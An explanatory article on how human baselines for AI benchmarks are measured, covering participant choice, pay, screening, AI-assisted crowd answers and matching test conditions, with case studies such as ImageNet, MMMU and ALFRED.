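# Human baselines in AI benchmarks: measuring people, setting task difficulty and reading the gap between humans and models

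## What a human baseline is and where the practice comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, tasks or episodes) with a fixed scoring rule, or metric, that researchers use to compare AI models. The metric is often accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, or, for items that require actions, success rate, the share of tasks completed in full. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on a benchmark's items under stated conditions. The human-model gap is the human baseline minus a model's score on the same metric, ideally on the same items. Benchmark papers often treat this gap as a measure of how much the model still has to improve and of how hard the tasks are.

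Any score should also be reported with the chance level and the ceiling. The chance level is the score expected from guessing or acting at random, which is 25% on questions with four options and 0.1% when the model must name one category out of 1,000. A score of 30% is close to worthless on the first test but respectable on the second, so careful comparisons correct for chance. The ceiling is the highest score anyone could get, and it can be well below 100% because answer keys contain errors and some questions have more than one right answer.

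Multimodal benchmarks combine text with images, video or sound. A model might have to name the object in a photograph or answer a question about a clip. Embodied benchmarks test an agent that perceives and acts in a simulated or physical space, or answers questions about acting in one. When the agent acts, each move changes what it sees next. Most people recognise objects and find their way around houses every day, so researchers who build these benchmarks want to know how people would do on them.

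### Room-to-Room

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced an embodied benchmark called Room-to-Room, in which an agent follows a written instruction through a building it has never seen. The instruction is about 29 words long and might be to go up the stairs and past the piano, turn right at the end of the hall, and wait by the antlers on the wall. Anderson and colleagues simulated the buildings from panoramic photographs of 90 real ones. The photographs were taken about 2.25 metres apart, and the agent moves by jumping between neighbouring spots. The shortest route to the goal averages about 10 metres. An episode is a success only if the agent decides to stop less than 3 metres from the goal, so passing through the right place is not enough.

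To get the human figure, Anderson and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do short paid tasks online, usually without special training. The workers followed 1,390 instructions, a third of the test set, by clicking from viewpoint to viewpoint. They had the same first-person view and information as the agent, and earned a bonus for stopping within 3 metres of the goal. Anderson and colleagues don't give the number of workers in their description of this test.

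| | Success rate | Path-weighted success | Average distance from the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 13.2% | 12% | 9.8 m |
| First model | 20.4% | 18% | 7.9 m |
| Crowd workers | 86.4% | 76% | 1.6 m |

The middle column is not in the original paper. It comes from the public leaderboard as of March 2022, which Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, a survey with the same main title, reproduce. Path-weighted success reduces the credit for a success in proportion to how much longer the agent's route was than a reference route:

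$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the length of the route the agent took. Someone who reaches the goal in 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.8. The fall from 86% to 76% means that successful human episodes scored about 0.88 on average.

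The two metrics can give very different results. One leaderboard entry reached 78% success, not far below people, by exploring an average of 687 metres per instruction, but its path-weighted success was 1%. Gu and colleagues list such entries separately and warn against comparing them directly with the rest.

In an embodied benchmark, the chance level depends on how "random" is defined. The random agent that scored 13% here turns to a random heading and then completes five forward moves, turning right whenever it cannot go forward. Every route in the dataset is four to six moves long, so making five moves helps the agent, and Anderson and colleagues call it "exploitative". A more aimless agent would presumably do worse. The first model scored only seven points above this version.

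### What researchers use the figure for

One use of a human baseline is to check that the tasks can be done. Anderson and colleagues took the 86.4% human success rate as a sign that the instructions were good, which seems right. If strangers on the internet can follow most of the instructions to within 3 metres of the goal, bad instructions cannot explain most of a model's failures. But 86.4% is not the highest possible score. Some of the remaining instructions may be impossible to follow (a few of the writers confused left and right), while others may be clear enough that a more careful worker would have succeeded. In about 4% of episodes, people came within 3 metres of the goal and then stopped somewhere else. The success rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

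A human baseline also calibrates difficulty. Crowd workers scored 73 points higher than random movement on Room-to-Room, a task that ordinary people could mostly do and the models of 2017 mostly could not. If people had scored 30%, the test would have been hard for them too. The human score doesn't explain why the task was hard for the model. Much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar surroundings. On validation data, the same model succeeded in 38.6% of episodes in buildings it had trained in and 21.8% in new ones.

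The third use of a human baseline is to give model scores a reference point. A success rate of 20.4% is hard to interpret by itself, and so is the progress that followed. By March 2022, the best methods that followed a single route without exploring the building first had reached 67% success and 60% path-weighted success. Comparing these with the human scores of 86% and 76% shows that most of the original gap had closed, but a fair amount remained. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, a developer with no human baseline should explain why and provide another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts.

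These uses do not all require the same people. Showing that a task is possible takes only one person who can do it, so it makes sense to look for the best. A reference point has to come from the group the comparison is about. The most famous human baseline in image recognition is an example of readers losing track of who was tested.

### The ImageNet figure

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers labelled by category. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a model's five guesses matched the label. The winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

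For comparison with those numbers, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) also reports how people did on the same task. Andrej Karpathy wrote the interface, which showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised.

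One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 from the test set with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The other annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of this second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. The statement that human error on ImageNet is about 5% therefore rests on the first annotator alone, who did some 25 hours of labelling at roughly one image a minute.

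Both annotators had labelled 204 of the images, and if an image counts as correct when either of them got it right, human error drops to 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on those images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal test in which five untrained people used Karpathy's interface with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. Depending on which of these figures is used as the baseline, a model with 6.7% error is either well behind people or far ahead of them.

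The 5.1% error rate became the human baseline against which models were compared. In February 2015, He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% on the full test set of 100,000 images, to their knowledge the first published result to surpass people on this challenge. The margin of 0.16 points would be two or three photographs in the annotator's sample of 1,500, and Russakovsky and colleagues had found about five wrong labels in that sample. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) has "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its full title, but its text is more careful. It notes that the human figure came from a single well-practised annotator and cautions that a better result on one dataset does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The model still failed on images that people find easy, especially where the answer depended on context.

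Other sources repeat the number without those details. The labelling interface's web page attributes 5.1% to "our best annotators", in the plural, after a lot of training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human" and credits ResNet, which won the contest later in 2015, as the first model to beat it. Measured against AI Impacts' figure for untrained people, models had already passed humans in 2012.

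### What relabelling found

ImageNet's labels were also a problem. Its makers had searched the web for pictures of a category and then asked workers whether that category was present, which left each image with one label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that this label can be arbitrary when the picture contains several objects, or when the list of categories contains both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They had crowd workers judge several candidate labels for each doubtful image. About 29% of the images they relabelled contained several objects or fell under synonymous categories. Where a recent model disagreed with the original label and only one could be right, the new labels matched the model's answer more often.

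This affects the comparison with humans because a model can learn which of several valid labels the labelling process tends to produce. In the category "desktop computer", 87% of the photographs also contain a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original one about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time. The models could learn the labelling tendencies from more than a million training images, while the human annotators had a few hundred practice images and 13 examples per category. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but creates another. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who sees a turtle can be marked correct by naming all five.

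Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the human test with these faults in mind. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, then gave a single answer for each of 1,000 images from the original validation set, with any valid label counting as correct. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, three to nine points above the early 2015 models that had prompted the first superhuman claims. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, and on the 590 categories of inanimate objects the best person scored above 99% and the best model 95%. Three of the five may have had an advantage because they had helped decide which labels were valid, but they then avoided the images for six months, and the highest score came from one of the two who had never seen them. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared newer models with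 that top scorer and found the models ahead over all categories, with people still slightly ahead on objects.

In the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) went through the 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 categories. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet's own labels by at most 1.2 points. Multimodal language models, which depend much less on those labels, gained 5 to 6 points. Human annotators are probably closer to the language models in this respect. If so, labelling errors lower people's scores more than those of the models they were compared with in 2015, which fits what Shankar and colleagues found.

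The 5.1% error rate is accurate for the one annotator it describes, but it became misleading when it was treated as the error rate of "humans". After practising on 500 images, that annotator labelled 1,500 photographs, choosing five categories out of 1,000 for each with example pictures alongside, and missed the original label on 5.1% of them. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns researchers who compare models with people to specify which population serves as the reference, since psychology already relies too heavily on participants from rich, Western, educated societies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses the same concern with a list of details: how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them, under what conditions they worked, and how their test differed from the model's. The Room-to-Room baseline likewise comes from a specific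 group, crowd workers who were offered a bonus and completed 86.4% of 1,390 episodes. Other people, or the same people without the bonus, might have produced a different number and therefore a different gap between humans and models.

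## Choosing the participants and getting careful work from them

Who should take the test depends on the claim the baseline has to support. To claim that a model sees or navigates about as well as an ordinary adult, researchers need to test ordinary adults. They usually use crowd workers, who are an imperfect substitute because people who do online tasks for money are not a random sample of the population. A claim about professional skill requires participants who have that skill. Researchers also often test whoever is nearby, such as colleagues, graduate students or student volunteers. Testing them is enough to show that the questions can be answered, but their average score is a poor estimate of "human performance" because they tend to be well educated, keen to do well and used to this sort of test.

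A model can look far better than it is when the people in the human baseline don't fit the claim being made. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents MERA Multi, a benchmark of 18 Russian-language tasks with images, sound and video. One task consists of university-level questions from 25 fields, including science, medicine and business. Averaged over two scoring rules, the human baseline on this task is 13% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 25%, nearly twice as high. The baseline came from crowd workers, who had no particular reason to know the material. They agreed with each other on only 45% of the answers, the lowest figure for any task in the benchmark. Their 13% is a fair estimate of how people do on exams in subjects they haven't studied, but it can't support any claim about scientists.

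### Who counts as an expert on MMMU

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt at an expert baseline for a multimodal benchmark, has a related problem with its use of the word "expert". The benchmark contains about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from art and business to medicine and engineering. Nearly all the questions come with an image, such as a chart, painting, music score or chemical structure, and about 94% are multiple choice. More than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, collected the questions, and the team then dropped roughly a tenth as too easy.

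A later version of the paper added human scores. The experts were reportedly 90 final-year university students, three for each subject, who answered the 30 questions in their own subject from the 900-question validation set. They could use textbooks but not the internet. In the paper, the worst experts scored 76.2%, the middle ones 82.6% and the best 88.6%, compared with about 22% for guessing.

An "expert" here is therefore someone about to finish a first degree. This is a sensible choice for exam questions, since the exams are written for students, and a working engineer who last used a Fourier transform twenty years ago might well do worse. But it is far from what most readers will take "expert" to mean, especially in medicine. Yue and colleagues present MMMU as a step towards measuring "Expert AGI", which they define, following an earlier taxonomy, as a system that reaches at least the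 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. They caution that MMMU scores don't map directly onto that percentile. The student scores don't provide a mapping either, because nobody knows where these 90 students would rank among skilled adults.

The three figures probably also overstate how much the students differed. No student took all 30 subjects, so 88.6% cannot be one person's score. Presumably it combines the top scorer of the three in each subject, and with only 30 questions each, luck alone will produce a top scorer. Suppose that all 90 students had the same 82.6% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard deviation of one student's score would then be

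$$\sqrt{\frac{0.826\times 0.174}{30}}\approx 0.069,$$

or 6.9 percentage points. The best of three such scores lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and the worst 0.85 below it, which gives 88.5% and 76.7%. These are almost exactly the published figures for the best and worst experts. Real students do differ in ability, and luck plays a somewhat smaller part when some questions are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Even so, 88.6% is weak evidence about what an unusually good student can do.

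This matters because models have now passed 88.6%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from a model-testing company, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on September 1, 2026 with 90.64%, and five other models also scored above 88.6%. Vals AI concludes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the upper end of the human range, and it has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. However, the human range comes from the original exam and the model scores come from MMMU Pro, a later and stricter version, so the people and the models did not answer the same set of questions.

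If the comparison holds up, the leading models do slightly better than final-year students who answer exam questions in their own subject with a textbook to hand. One model does this in all 30 subjects, which no student was asked to do and presumably none could. This is a substantial result, but the study did not test practising doctors or engineers, so it does not show that the models outperform them.

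### How far the choice of people moves the score

On some tasks, changing the participants is enough to reverse the conclusion. In *The wallpaper is ugly*, Pate and Wong (2024) trained a model to locate someone in a building from that person's description of the surroundings, using photographs from the same collection as Room-to-Room. For the human test, workers on Mechanical Turk read a description and picked the matching panorama out of 20 from the same building. A choice counted as a success if it was the right picture, was less than 3 metres from the right spot or showed the right room. Random choice succeeds 12% of the time.

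The workers succeeded 57% of the time on average and the best model 63%, and Pate and Wong report that the model outperformed humans in their evaluation. However, some workers succeeded 60–70% of the time and others only 20–30%. In an informal pilot, graduate students who knew the dataset and the task well reached about 70%. The model was thus better than the average worker, about as good as the better workers and worse than the students.

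Pate and Wong suggest that the students may be the better guide to good human performance, but they lacked the resources to give students the whole test. The right group depends on the use. Pate and Wong mention search and rescue as one application, and the natural comparison there is a trained person who knows the building, so the students seem a better match than the workers. Neither group could have come near 100%, because houses tend to have several similar bathrooms and some descriptions fit more than one place.

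On other tasks the choice of participants hardly matters. *Thinking in Structures* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions about photographs of roofs, bridges, towers and similar structures. A typical task is to rank four beams by their real length, which the photograph distorts. Six adults with basic structural knowledge averaged 91.6%, against 33.6% for the best of 31 models and about 13% for random ordering. A sceptic could object that the gap reflects engineering knowledge that the participants had and the models lacked.

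Yang and colleagues checked this by giving 100 of the questions to people without an engineering background, after an introduction of less than ten minutes. These laypeople scored 91%, and people with a basic engineering background scored 92% on the same questions. The check is small, and they do not report the size of either group, so it could have missed a difference of several points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one large enough to explain the 58-point gap between people and the best model. Other researchers could easily run the same check. If both groups score the same on a sample of the items, the less specialised group, which is easier to recruit, can answer the rest.

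GPQA, which Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a text-only benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It provides the clearest measurement of how much expertise affects human scores. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, against a chance level of 25%, even though they had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

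Effort and general ability cannot account for most of the 31-point difference between the experts and non-experts, since the non-experts had plenty of both. A model that scored 50% would be far ahead of the non-experts and well behind the experts. The experts' score also rises from 65% to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect, so even with well-chosen participants, the baseline depends on how one treats slips.

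Researchers have to decide which people to test as well as how many. In *MANBench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier human baselines for their small and uniform samples. They recruited 575 participants in China for a benchmark of 1,314 picture-and-text questions. The participants averaged 62.3%, and the best model scored 60.0%. The paper also reports a "best human" score of 90.9%, from a 21-year-old student with a strong background in mathematics and computer science, experience of programming contests and the highest grades in the class. A model that scored 75% would be well above the average participant but well below this student.

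The average also combines very different results on different kinds of questions. The 575 participants averaged 37% on questions that require factual knowledge, where the best model scored 86%, and 82% on questions that ask which fragment completes a picture, where the best model scored 53%. A more educated group would presumably have narrowed the first gap without changing the second much. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the wider human population and that highly educated people were already overrepresented in it, with 40.5% holding a bachelor's degree.

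| Study | Chance level | Less prepared people | More prepared people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pate and Wong | 12% | Mechanical Turk workers: 57% | Graduate students who knew the data: about 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | 13% | Laypeople after a short introduction: 91% | People with basic engineering background: 92% |
| Rein and colleagues | 25% | Specialists in other fields: 34% | Specialists in the field: 65% |
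| Zhou and colleagues | 24% | 575 recruited participants: 62% | One outstanding student: 91% |

### Pay, time and practice

Suitable participants can still score badly if they rush. Studies usually address this through pay, and how they pay affects what people try to do. A flat fee per task rewards speed. The Room-to-Room bonus rewarded accuracy on what the researchers were measuring. Pate and Wong used the threat of losing pay, telling workers not to guess randomly because random answers could not be approved. None of these studies compared different payments on the same items, so they don't show how many points a bonus adds.

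The human test in MANBench shows why the expected time matters as much as the fee. Zhou and colleagues estimated that all 1,314 questions would take about ten hours, or 27 seconds each, so they split them into ten parts of about 131 questions. They paid participants $2 for a survey that they expected to take 20 minutes. If each survey was one of these parts, 20 minutes allows about 9 seconds a question. At 27 seconds a question, the survey would take an hour, and the pay would be $2 an hour instead of $6. The outstanding student spent 14.3 hours on 1,021 questions, or about 50 seconds each. Time spent, rather than ability, may therefore explain some of the difference between 62% and 91%.

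The second problem with the student's score of 90.9% is that it counts only the questions answered. Participants could skip questions that seemed too hard or unclear, and this student skipped 293. Dividing the 934 correct answers by all 1,314 questions gives 71%, and random guesses on the skipped ones would have brought the total to about 76%. Skipping is useful in a pilot because it helps to find bad questions, but in a baseline it lets people choose which questions count towards their score.

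The right amount of practice is harder to judge, because too little and too much both distort the result. Choosing among 20 disconnected panoramas is an odd task, as Pate and Wong point out, and some errors on a first attempt will come from that oddness. A few practice items remove those errors. With hundreds of items, participants begin to learn the dataset as well as the format. On ImageNet, the annotator who practised on 500 images had less than half the error rate of the one who practised on 100, though the two may also have differed in talent or patience. For a claim about ordinary adults, the ten-minute introduction in SSI-Bench seems about right, because it explains what the questions mean without teaching engineering. A paper should then describe the baseline as a score for laypeople who have had that introduction.

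MERA Multi gives a rare itemised account of what all this costs. Chervyakov and colleagues usually collected five answers per item from crowd workers. Their expenses add up to roughly $22,000 for the 18 tasks, and almost half of that went on a single task with 2,922 questions about everyday images. Hourly pay ranged from $1.10 to $11.04, leaving aside one entry that is evidently a misprint. For three tasks they hired experts as well as crowd workers:

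| Task | Group | Answers per item | Total cost | Cost per answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | Crowd | 5 | $120 | $0.06 | 90% |
| Natural science | Experts | 3 | $123 | $0.10 | 97% |
| School science | Crowd | 5 | $1,294 | $0.15 | 68% |
| School science | Experts | 3 | $1,271 | $0.24 | 81% |
| Mathematics | Crowd | 5 | $215 | $0.01 | 85% |
| Mathematics | Experts | 5 | $1,364 | $0.09 | 83% |

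In the two science tasks, an expert answer cost about 1.7 times as much as a crowd answer. The total costs were nearly equal because Chervyakov and colleagues collected three expert answers per item instead of five. They collected fewer because few specialists were available who had not already helped write the questions. That shortage may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

In mathematics the difference was larger. Dividing the cost per answer by the hourly rate gives about four minutes per answer for the experts and 47 seconds for the crowd, which is short for a mathematics problem with a diagram. But the experts' hourly rate was $1.35, which is so low that either the figure is wrong or the term "expert" needs explaining. The mathematics experts agreed with each other no more than the crowd did, so agreement alone would not have shown which group took more care.

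### Screening and the bias it brings

Some participants click at random even when they are well paid, which lowers the average. If one worker in ten guessed on Pate and Wong's task while the others averaged 57%, the overall figure would be 52.5%. Most studies therefore screen participants. Before the test, a platform can restrict a task to workers whose past work was nearly always approved. During the test, researchers insert attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a particular line, or hidden test items. These items look like any other question, but the researchers already know the answers and use them to judge the participant. In MERA Multi, errors on hidden test items automatically lowered a worker's skill rating.

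Removing people after seeing how they did can distort the human baseline. Pate and Wong discarded the data of every worker with a success rate below 20%. This cut-off is above the 12% expected from guessing, so it should catch many random clickers. But it also removes anyone who tried and was bad at the task, which can only raise the average. The lowest individual scores that Pate and Wong report, 20–30%, begin at the cut-off, so we don't know how much lower honest workers would have scored.

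A cut-off of this kind is also unreliable when people answer only a few items. If each worker answers five, a random guesser with a 12% chance on each item has a 47% chance of getting at least one right and staying in the data. An honest worker with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of getting none right and being excluded. With 30 items each, only about one guesser in seven would stay in. Researchers who plan to exclude people should therefore give each participant enough items to judge them by.

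For their final cleaning, Chervyakov and colleagues instead removed workers who kept making errors and whose answers did not match the majority's. This is harmless on easy tasks, since a person who often disagrees with a majority that is 95% correct is probably not paying attention. On specialised questions the majority may be wrong, and then the rule penalises the one participant who knows the subject. The rule also raises agreement among the remaining workers, so high agreement after filtering is partly a product of the filter, as is any score based on the majority's answer.

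Readers need both the average over everyone who took part, which is probably too low because of careless answers, and the average after exclusions, which is probably too high because of exclusion bias. If the two differ by a point or two, the choice of exclusion rule does not matter, but if they differ by ten, the baseline depends mostly on the rule. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the rule before they look at any scores. They can also judge participants on hidden items that do not count towards the baseline and are so easy that only an inattentive person would miss them. Missing one of these items is evidence of carelessness, whereas missing a benchmark item may just reflect its difficulty, which is what the researchers set out to measure.

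### Participants who ask a model

Since 2023, human baselines have also faced the risk that the answers may not come from humans. In the first estimate of the problem, made that year, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise a text and concluded from a classifier and keystroke records that 33–46% of them had used a language model.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin paid 250 people on two platforms in July and August 2025 to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, pasting, mouse movements and switches to other browser tabs. Under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, had apparently used a model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so the traditional filter of requiring a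 high approval rate did not prevent this.

These are estimates from behaviour, with about 50 people in each condition and no way to confirm what anyone did. They also come from written opinions, which are tedious for people to write but easy for a chatbot. Clicking on one of four pictures is less work, so people are probably less tempted to use a chatbot for it. Still, the difference between the platforms is too large to attribute to chance, and a baseline collected on Mechanical Turk today deserves much more suspicion than the 2017 baseline for Room-to-Room.

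Recruiting through Prolific doesn't guarantee human answers either. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study that lacked protection against bots and received an alarming number of answers that seemed to come from them. Estimates of the number differed between automated classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports.

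A simple model shows what this does to a benchmark. Let $h$ be the score that people get by themselves, $m$ the score of the AI model under test, and $a$ the share of the "human" answers that really come from that model. If people turn to the model equally often on all items, the measured baseline is $b=(1-a)h+am$, and therefore

$$b-m=(1-a)(h-m).$$

If a fraction $a$ of the participants' answers come from the model under test, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-a$. With 30% of answers from the model, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. When the model is better than people, its lead shrinks by the same proportion. The distortion can be worse if participants use a stronger model than the one under test, because the "human" baseline may then exceed what the people could have scored on their own.

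The same equation is somewhat reassuring about tests on which models do badly. The six people who took SSI-Bench scored 91.6%, while the best model scored 33.6%. Even if they got every question they answered themselves right, at most 13% of their answers could have come from a model that weak. This argument doesn't work for an exam like MMMU, where the leading models now do as well as the students, so baselines are hardest to protect on tests where people and models score most alike.

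Researchers often fail to notice AI-generated answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had received such answers without recognising them. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors, which are unreliable, and nine had learned of the AI use from the workers themselves. More than a third had rejected submissions, and as many had blocked workers. Rejecting or blocking people only because their writing seems too polished is another form of exclusion bias, one that affects people who write well.

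Researchers have tried several ways to stop participants from using AI, with mixed results. The easiest is to ask them not to. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 participants on Prolific, they found no sign that any of them had used it. They did not try the request on Mechanical Turk, where they expected the platform's general problems with data quality to hide any effect. There they disabled copying and pasting instead, which reduced the use of models but lowered the quality of the data, presumably because some people who could no longer paste an answer put little effort into writing one. Ordinary attention checks don't help, because language models pass them, arguably more reliably than people do.

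Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding questions and instructions aimed at AI systems. These questions and instructions are meant partly for browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey on their own. When Xu and Malkin tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Researchers cannot rely on this, because the result could change with a different agent or a more insistent user.

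Keystroke records are little help when participants answer an image question with a single click. Time per item and switches between browser tabs are still useful, although someone can photograph the screen with a phone and leave no trace in either. Unlike an opinion survey, a benchmark has an answer key, so researchers can also check whether a participant makes the same unusual mistakes as a popular chatbot on the same items. A match is a reason to look more closely. The most dependable protection is to supervise participants while they work, as the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, did in paid in-person sessions. Supervision costs more per person and limits recruitment to people who can come to the room, so researchers lose some of the range of participants that makes online platforms attractive.

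## Giving people and models the same task

People and models never take quite the same test, because a person looks at a screen and clicks, while a model receives an image as numbers and returns text. Many of the differences are harmless, but some change the score by tens of points. Researchers should match the instructions, the practice and worked examples, what each side sees and hears and how often, the available actions, the tools, the time and the number of attempts. Where they can't match a condition, they should report the difference.

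### ALFRED

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) matched most of these conditions in a very small human test. ALFRED is a benchmark of chores in simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. The agent gets a goal and step-by-step instructions, which crowd workers wrote after watching a video of the chore. It sees the room from its own viewpoint and has 13 actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects and one for stopping. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or more than 10 failed actions, such as walking into a wall. Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent that slices the only apple in the kitchen can no longer put a whole one in the fridge.

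Five people each did 20 tasks in rooms that the models had not trained in. The participants used a keyboard and mouse, had the same actions and limits as the models, and could get used to the simulator first. They completed 91.0% of the tasks, with a path-weighted success of 85.8%. The first models completed at most 0.5% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and an agent that acted at random completed none.

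ALFRED's path-weighted success counts actions instead of metres and compares them with a demonstration by planning software that was given the location of everything in the room. People's path-weighted score of 85.8 is 0.94 times their success rate of 91.0, so those who succeeded took only slightly more actions than the software, presumably because the instructions told them where to go.

Shridhar and colleagues concluded that the instructions fit the demonstrations well, a modest claim that the test supports. Five people of unstated background cannot represent adults in general, and 100 attempts leave their success rate uncertain by several percentage points either way. But the people had the same instructions, actions and limits as the models, so none of these can explain why the models almost always failed.

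People and models still did not face exactly the same task. A person with a mouse can presumably select a mug by clicking on it, whereas a model has to outline it. The participants had also used real kitchens all their lives, while the models had learned from about 21,000 sets of instructions with demonstrations. These differences matter little when the gap is 90 points, but if it were five points, someone would have to check how much of it came from drawing outlines.

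### Experience and instructions

Researchers cannot give a model a person's lifetime of experience, so they have to choose which experience to match. The SIMA Team (2025) made this choice in two ways in *SIMA 2*. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games and follows instructions such as "gather wood". Like a human player, it sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

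In the games that SIMA 2 had trained on, the human baseline came from experienced players who had helped to record its training data. This seems a reasonable match because both the agent and the players knew the games. Game training made a large difference to the agent. Gemini Pro, which is more capable than the model inside SIMA 2 but lacked this training, completed only 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 nearly closed the gap with the experienced players on average, though it remained clearly behind in combat and resource gathering.

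Two other games were new to the agent: the Viking survival game ASKA, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. For these, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played either one, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. The team counted only first attempts, because players learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. People completed about 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA and 19% of 16 tasks in MineDojo.

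The SIMA Team describes the agent's ability in these games as approaching that of a first-time player, but shows its success rates only as bars in a chart. The team also reports that SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by over 10% in each game. If this means percentage points, SIMA 2 must have completed more than 10% of the tasks. The newcomers completed 32% in ASKA and 19% in MineDojo, so SIMA 2 would have trailed them by less than 22 points and less than 9 points, assuming that their tasks were as hard as the full set. Experienced players would presumably have scored far higher than the newcomers, and the same agent would have looked much worse against them.

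A further experiment in ASKA used another human reference, people who had played the game for several hours or more. The agent practised a fixed set of tasks repeatedly while a Gemini model scored its attempts, and its average score eventually exceeded theirs. By then it had practised the exact tasks in the test, whereas the people had experience of the game in general. A reader could defensibly conclude from the same paper that DeepMind's agent is almost as good as a beginner at ASKA or that it is better than an experienced player, because the two comparisons involve different amounts of practice for both the agent and the people.

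Even a few minutes of instruction can determine whether people or models do better on a task. Lakretz and colleagues compared how well people and language models handle nested phrases. In "the dog that the girls near the tree chase barks", for example, the verb "chase" must agree with "girls" and "barks" with "dog". Models handled the hardest sentences of this type less reliably than people did. However, the people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models got only the sentences.

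Andrew Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, made the conditions more alike by giving large language models a short prompt. The prompt contained much less material than the human training, but with it the models did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the human test had included. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, he found that people might have been no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first. The human advantage had depended on training that only the people received.

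Lampinen's result is about one kind of sentence, but the reason behind it applies widely. Participants in a laboratory know that they are supposed to answer correctly, and a researcher has just explained what counts as correct. A language model given only a sentence has to continue it, with no indication that this is a grammar test. A prompt with a few examples gives the model roughly what the briefing gives people. Researchers who brief people carefully but test a model without such a prompt are partly measuring the effect of the briefing.

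### What each side sees and hears

Researchers who test people on sound and video must decide whether to allow replays. In *AVI-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 28 models on tasks that combine sound with images or video, and had six people do a subset of the tasks. The people could replay the clips as often as they liked. They averaged 92.6% over 11 tasks, on which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 58.2%. The smallest gap was 11 points, on questions that test whether a misleading soundtrack makes a model report things that are not in the picture. The largest was 74 points, on simple questions about unfamiliar sights and sounds with little meaning, where the people scored 90.6% and the model 16.5%.

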